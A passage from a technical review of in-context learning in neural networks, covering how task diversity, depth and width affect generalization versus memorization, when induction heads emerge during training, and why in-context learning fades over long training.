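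$$(3, 5) = 3\,(1, 2) - (0, 1), \qquad z = 3 \times 18 - 6 = 48 \equiv 19 \pmod{29}.$$

The simpler method often fails even with a long context. A random pair of inputs has about a 1 in 30 chance of being a usable multiple for a given query, so 31 random examples include none about 35% of the time.

He and colleagues attribute the 2-layer network's failure to limited capacity, but it probably had enough storage. Its layers had about 6.3 million weights, while a complete table of answers for 256 tasks would have only $256 \times 841 = 215{,}296$ entries. The network may instead have had too few layers to carry out the necessary steps in sequence. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because depth changed both the number of steps and the number of weights. A wider 2-layer network would be a useful comparison.

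The same figures make it doubtful that the deeper networks stopped memorizing because they ran out of storage. They had even more weights, but they still learned to solve new tasks when the pool was large enough. However, training may not easily fill in a table even when a network has enough weights to store it, so the speed of memorizing may matter more than the space available.

### How size can both help and hurt

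The results from regression and modular arithmetic are compatible if size affects two separate requirements. A network first needs enough capacity to carry out the general solution. Kirsch and colleagues also found that transformers below a certain size did not learn new image tasks from examples, however many tasks they had trained on. Once a network is large enough, extra capacity can help it memorize, so preventing memorization takes more tasks.

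For a fixed pool of tasks, making a network larger could therefore first improve its performance on new tasks and then worsen it. A pool of 8,192 regression tasks is above the threshold of the 4-layer transformer but below that of the 8-layer one. With more training, the smaller network's predictions should move towards those of ridge regression, and the larger network's should move away from them. The larger network may still be more accurate on new tasks if training stops early enough.

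The threshold also depends on architecture, not only size. In Tong and Pehlevan's experiments, perceptrons needed somewhat more regression tasks than transformers did. This may be because memorizing and learning the general solution compete during training, and perceptrons learn the general solution more slowly relative to memorizing.

### When depth makes no difference

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured diversity by how much the training tasks differed from each other. Their tasks were linear regressions in 10 dimensions with weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere. They drew the training vectors from a cap around a fixed direction and tested the networks on vectors pointing almost the opposite way. A cap of 180 degrees covers the whole sphere.

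When the cap extended less than about 120 degrees from its centre, the network solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse on tasks outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well on both. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would rule out every vector outside the cap, so a network that solves tasks there is not simply minimizing its training loss. Noise in the labels raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The dimension of the problem had little effect on the threshold, even though a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions and only 75% in 3.

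Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all had a threshold near 120 degrees. The main experiments varied the angle in steps of 15 degrees, so a small effect of depth could have gone unnoticed, but there was clearly no large one. In the small regression transformer, by contrast, the threshold rose with depth.

Specializing in a cap probably takes much less storage than memorizing separate tasks. A network needs to store only the cap's direction and angle, which is 11 numbers in 10 dimensions, so extra layers would help little with storage. Even a 2-layer network was also large enough to learn the general solution here.

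Goddard and colleagues compared the three depths only with a pool of 2,048 tasks, so their result doesn't show whether deeper networks need more tasks. In experiments with 10-layer networks, they varied both the number of tasks and the size of the cap. When the tasks were few and widely spread, the networks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Both the number of tasks and their spread therefore mattered, and capacity may affect only the number needed.

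### Larger networks in games

*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2023) tested transformers with 1, 10, 30 and 100 million parameters on MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. The networks trained on recordings of expert play from 12 games with 100,000 levels in total. In the test, a network saw one recording from a new game and then had to play that game.

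Average scores rose with size up to 30 million parameters and then levelled off. Size made little difference without a recording, so larger networks scored higher mainly because they learned better from the context. They did so even though they could presumably have memorized 12 games more easily.

The number of games may be the wrong measure of diversity because each game has many randomly generated levels with different layouts. A network that relied on memory would have to store what to do in all of them. In separate experiments, scores improved as the number of training levels rose to about 30,000 and as the number of games rose to eight. Every training sequence also included at least two recordings from the same level, so the context was always useful.

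Raparthy and colleagues varied network size, the number of games and the number of levels separately. Larger networks did better when trained on one large dataset, but the experiments did not show whether they needed more diverse data. Training networks of each size on different numbers of levels would show whether the larger ones start to rely on memory when there are fewer levels to learn.

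## Depth, size and the timing of emergence and loss

Size could affect whether in-context learning appears, when it appears during training, and whether it lasts. In transformers, whether it appears can depend on depth, because a standard induction head needs two attention layers. In language models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, size had no detectable effect on when induction heads began to form. On the Omniglot test, in-context learning faded at about the same rate in transformers of different depths, but more slowly in wider ones. There is much less evidence for other architectures.

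### Why one layer is usually not enough

To continue the sequence "gimel, 412, psi, 87, gimel" with 412, the network's last position must give most of its attention to the position that holds 412. In the first layer, the key at that position depends only on 412 and its place in the sequence. The key would be the same if psi had come before 412, so it contains nothing that the query from the final "gimel" can match.

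A second layer removes the problem. A previous-token head in the first layer copies gimel to the position of 412, where the query from the last gimel can match it in the second layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head in each layer is enough, without any feed-forward layers. The first head can use only positions and the second only content. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers also suffice when the network has to match several preceding symbols instead of one, whereas earlier constructions needed three layers.

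Trained networks split the computation between layers in the same way. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept their effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

A single layer can solve the task if it is wide enough to carry the whole context to the last position. Each earlier position could write its token into its own part of a very long vector, and a decoding step after the attention layer could then find gimel in that vector and read the next entry. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can't do much better than this. With $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, it needs

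$$h\,m\,p \geq c\,n$$

for sequences of length $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows with $\log n$. If sequences grow from a thousand tokens to a million, the single layer must become about a thousand times larger, while the two-layer network only needs about twice the precision.

The proof resembles the counting argument for copying in fixed-state networks. The input has $k$ bits with a marker before each one, a question mark for the bit that the network has to report and a 0 for the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. If the bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the network has to report the third, the sequence is "0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?" and the answer is 0. In a single layer, the bits make the same contribution to the last position wherever the first question mark stands. This contribution consists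 of roughly $m$ numbers per head, with about $p$ bits each. Since the network can recover any of the $k$ bits from this same contribution when the question mark moves, the contribution must hold at least $k$ bits.

This bound matters for long contexts but implies little about short ones, such as the 17 tokens of the Omniglot test. The clearest training result comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, in which a one-layer transformer never learned in context, even with only two Omniglot pairs and a query as input. The model had attention but no feed-forward layer to do the decoding, so it doesn't test the exception for wide layers.

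In the same experiments, two-layer networks learned in context only with learned position vectors, and failed with sinusoidal or rotary encoding. Deeper networks do not have this restriction. The two-layer result is evidence against Lee and colleagues' guess that rotary embeddings favour in-context learning, at least for such small networks.

### When induction heads start to form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They found that, in models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed and the in-context score improved abruptly during a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The training loss showed a bump at the same time. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of the bump, the timing of the heads' formation and the improvement shifted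 too. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large models.

Aoyama and colleagues later tried to predict, before training starts, when emergence would occur. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters (2, 12 and 24 layers), each on a billion tokens of web text. They also examined checkpoints of six pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In their own models, they varied the batch size (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

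To detect induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues gave each model a random sequence, usually 50 tokens long, twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came next in the first copy. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that next token. They plotted the best head's score over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and defined emergence as the point where the flat start meets the steep rise.

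For batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of updates before emergence is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, this gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800.$$

Each update uses $16 \times 1{,}024 = 16{,}384$ tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. The table compares the formula's predictions with the averages that Aoyama and colleagues measured over three random seeds.

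| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula is a useful approximation, but some of its errors exceed 30%. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and measured numbers of tokens at emergence. This makes the fit look somewhat better than it is, because both token counts are the number of updates multiplied by batch size $B$ and context size $C$. When they predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

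According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads emerge after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. If models were trained with different batch sizes, comparing them at equal numbers of tokens could therefore make an effect of batch size look like an effect of model size.

### The missing effect of model size

Aoyama and colleagues first fitted a version of the formula that included model size $M$. They dropped $M$ because its exponent was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.125, p = 0.966). Within that interval, emergence in a model a hundred times larger could come from 1.8 times sooner to 1.8 times later. The data therefore rule out a large effect of size but not a moderate one. All models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, so the study did not test models this large under other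 training settings.

A possible reason for the small effect is that larger models don't need a larger induction circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports 3 to 11 induction heads in models from 124 million to about a billion parameters. The smallest model had 3 to 6 among its 144 heads, and a billion-parameter OLMo had 3 among 256. If training has to form only a few induction heads at any size, the other heads may make little difference to when in-context learning starts.

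The training data may matter more for when the circuit is complete. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on DCLM, a web dataset, but after about 6 billion in a model trained on the Pile, a more varied collection. The two DCLM models took about equally long. Both used about a billion parameters for each token, although one of them, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, had 7 billion in total. The three models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A circuit also reaches its final size later than the prefix-matching score first rises.

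Adding depth during training by duplicating layers can multiply induction heads that have already formed. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, one model started with four layers and grew by duplicating existing ones. At the end of training, twelve of its strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original network. A model that had all its layers from the start showed no comparable pattern of repeated heads.

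More layers can also hurt performance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that deeper transformers did worse than a one-layer network on a synthetic task that needs a single attention pattern. More heads consistently reduced the final loss on both of the paper's tasks. These results concern how well networks learned a pattern, so they don't contradict the lack of an effect on timing in language models.

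### The repetition that induction heads need

Aoyama and colleagues' models formed no induction heads at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of passages of these lengths contained no repeated pair of adjacent tokens, so copying a continuation from earlier in the context would almost never have helped.

To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected text to vary the share of passages that contained repeated pairs. No induction heads formed when that share was only 30%. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and higher but had no significant effect on when the rise began. This could help explain why the circuit was complete sooner on the Pile, which Aoyama and colleagues found more repetitive than the web datasets they examined, though those datasets did not include DCLM.

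In a further experiment, they trained 60 models with 50 million parameters on artificial text with controlled repetition. They distinguished two properties:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens after which the same token comes next as before.

In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A again precedes B and the second E again precedes F, but the other two repeats don't have their old successors. Reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

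$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only 1% are. Reliability mattered more than frequency, and at a reliability of 0.1 no induction heads formed at any frequency. In the Omniglot test, burstiness raises both frequency and reliability, because the query's class returns with the same label each time.

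These results concern whether a head copies from earlier text, which is only part of in-context learning. In the experiments with growing networks, function-vector heads, which extract the task from a set of examples, emerged later than induction heads. A formula for when induction heads emerge therefore does not predict when a model will become good at few-shot tasks.

### Longer contexts in a minimal task

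*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, derives mathematically how long an induction head takes to form during training. In the task, a simplified two-layer transformer receives $N$ pairs of random items and labels and has to output the label of a repeated item. The time to form an induction head grows in proportion to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

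The three necessary connections develop in the reverse of the order in which the trained network uses them. The output connection develops first. Before training, the second attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, and the correct label makes up only about $1/N$ of it. The learning signal is therefore proportional to $1/N$, and the output connection takes time proportional to $N$ to develop. The second layer then begins to match the query with earlier items. Since the untrained first layer also passes only a weak trace of each item to its label, the signal is now proportional to $1/N^2$. The previous-item connection develops last, and quickly, once the other two are in place.

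The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that training uses the whole data distribution at every step, and that all items, labels and positions are perpendicular. It also assumes that only these three connections change and that the query is always about the last pair. Experiments with the simplified network agreed with the predicted growth. The formula depends on the number of pairs but not on the network's width, provided the network is wide enough to keep the inputs perpendicular. This is consistent with the lack of a model-size effect in language models, but the simplified task differs too much from ordinary text to explain it.

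Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts led to emergence after fewer updates, which seems to contradict this, but the two kinds of training differ. A language model predicts every token, so a longer sequence gives it more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the network answers one query however long the context is, so each extra pair only adds another wrong place to look. A longer context makes the search harder in text too, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this could eventually outweigh the benefits.

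Their own measurements offer some support. Between contexts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the number of updates fell by only about 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. Muşat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that burstiness could speed up emergence by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the context the network effectively has to search.

### Why in-context learning fades

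A model may stop using an induction head after it has formed. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 Omniglot experiment with a P(bursty) of 1 and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original runs. In-context accuracy peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. The 2022 runs had stopped before the peak, so in-context learning had seemed stable at this level of burstiness.

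The loss of in-context learning was surprising because every training sequence was bursty, so the network never needed to memorize. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always gives a little weight to the wrong items, and that the network can remove this last error during training by relying more on memorized labels.

Depth did not prevent the loss of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues saw no consistent effect of depth on how high in-context accuracy peaked, when it peaked or how fast it then fell. The 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one. The study used only two random seeds per setting, so it could have missed a modest effect. Depth had raised the diversity threshold in a small regression transformer, so it can affect how a network balances memory and context without making in-context learning last.

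In wider networks, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly. To test whether width itself improves in-context learning, Singh and colleagues trained networks of several widths, some on data that required in-context learning and others on data that required memorizing. Greater width consistently improved memorizing but not in-context learning. They concluded that the two kinds of learning compete for space in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next, and that a wider network leaves more room for both.

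The comparison makes it less likely that width helps only by improving in-context learning, but it doesn't directly measure competition between in-context learning and memorization. It also shows that a larger capacity to memorize need not make a network stop using its context sooner. The widest networks memorized best when memorization was the only strategy that worked, yet they relied on the context for longer when both strategies worked.

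Raising the number of classes in the training data from 1,600 to 12,800 also gave in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline. More images per class raised the peak too, but made the decline steeper. When Singh and colleagues kept the total at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes with 20 images each sustained in-context learning better than 1,600 classes with 160. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably, and at an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.

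Weight decay seemed to stop the decline in in-context learning over the period tested, although too much of it brought the decline back. It worked when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. This fits the idea that the memory that displaces in-context learning is mostly stored outside the attention layers.

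### What replaces it

The 2025 experiments on strategy coopetition, by several of the same researchers, changed this account. They used a two-layer attention-only transformer, 12,800 classes and sequences with two pairs before the query. After in-context learning had faded, the network's accuracy at naming a label from memory alone was still only 0.08%, where chance is about 0.008%. But if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong character, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time.

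Suppose gimel had the label 412 in training, and the context now pairs psi with 412 and another character with 87. When gimel is the query, the network outputs 412. It selects this label from those in the context using what it memorized in training, but it needs the label to be there. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It helps explain why, in the 2023 results, accuracy on the memory test rose only very slowly as in-context learning disappeared. That test never includes the correct label in the context, so it would have missed most of what the network had learned.

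The change takes place in the first layer. While the network learns in context, the first layer connects each label with the character before it. Later, the label's position attends mainly to itself, and the second layer matches the query to the label directly. To test this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. Once the initial learning was over, this swap barely changed the network's behavior. When they froze the first layer at a given moment, the network kept the strategy it had at that moment. The one-layer network, which could not learn in context, learned the final strategy just as well as the two-layer one.

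Because both strategies use the same second layer, they help each other as well as compete. On data that only in-context learning could solve, networks got stuck for a long time when trained from scratch but learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. In-context learning can therefore appear more easily when it isn't the only way to succeed, which is similar to Tong and Pehlevan's finding that repeated clusters helped networks learn from examples. But once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, further training on bursty sequences no longer produced in-context learning.

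The researchers captured this in a small model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The error of the in-context strategy, $E_{\text{context}}$, depends on the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the error of the hybrid strategy, $E_{\text{hybrid}}$, depends on $d$, $b$ and $c$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, and $a$ and $d$ stand for the two possible uses of the first layer. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simulations, $d$ had 160 numbers and $a$ only 20, so the in-context strategy developed faster. It persists if $\mu$ is zero, but if $\mu$ is above zero, even a perfect in-context strategy leaves some loss, and the slower hybrid strategy eventually replaces it.

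This suggested that in-context learning might last if its disadvantage in accuracy were removed. The researchers replaced the matching drawing in the context with an exact copy of the query image, so the network no longer had to match images that differed. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network trained on the longer 2023 sequences. Bratulić and colleagues had also found less decay with exact copies.

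Without exact copies, in-context learning faded much more slowly in the 12-layer network than in the two-layer one. The larger network also had feed-forward layers and longer sequences, so this doesn't show that size slows the decline. Adding feed-forward layers to the two-layer network could produce a different result. With five drawings per class, in-context learning disappeared and later came back, so even a long decline is not always permanent.

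### Size in other architectures

The two-layer requirement applies to transformers. A single Mamba layer can do both steps, using its convolution for one and its state for the other. Recurrent networks have no comparable minimum depth. Chan and colleagues' LSTMs failed at both depths tested, and Lee and colleagues averaged their results over depths, so neither experiment shows how depth affects the chance of success.

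Model size might affect timing differently in non-transformer architectures, since the formula for emergence is based only on transformers. Lee and colleagues saw abrupt gains in most of their thirteen architectures, but they trained each language model at a single size. A simple extension would be to measure the same gain in Mamba models of several sizes, with batch and context size held constant.

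Recurrent networks can also lose in-context learning. Lee and colleagues' best recurrent networks lost most of theirs on the Omniglot test, while Mamba's best run hardly declined. Mamba may decline with longer training, as Singh and colleagues' transformers did when trained for 50 million steps. The recurrent networks may have lost in-context learning for a different reason than those transformers, because Lee and colleagues' recurrent and Mamba runs used a P(bursty) of 0.9, where one sequence in ten rewards memorizing. No one has measured how width affects how long in-context learning lasts in recurrent networks or Mamba.
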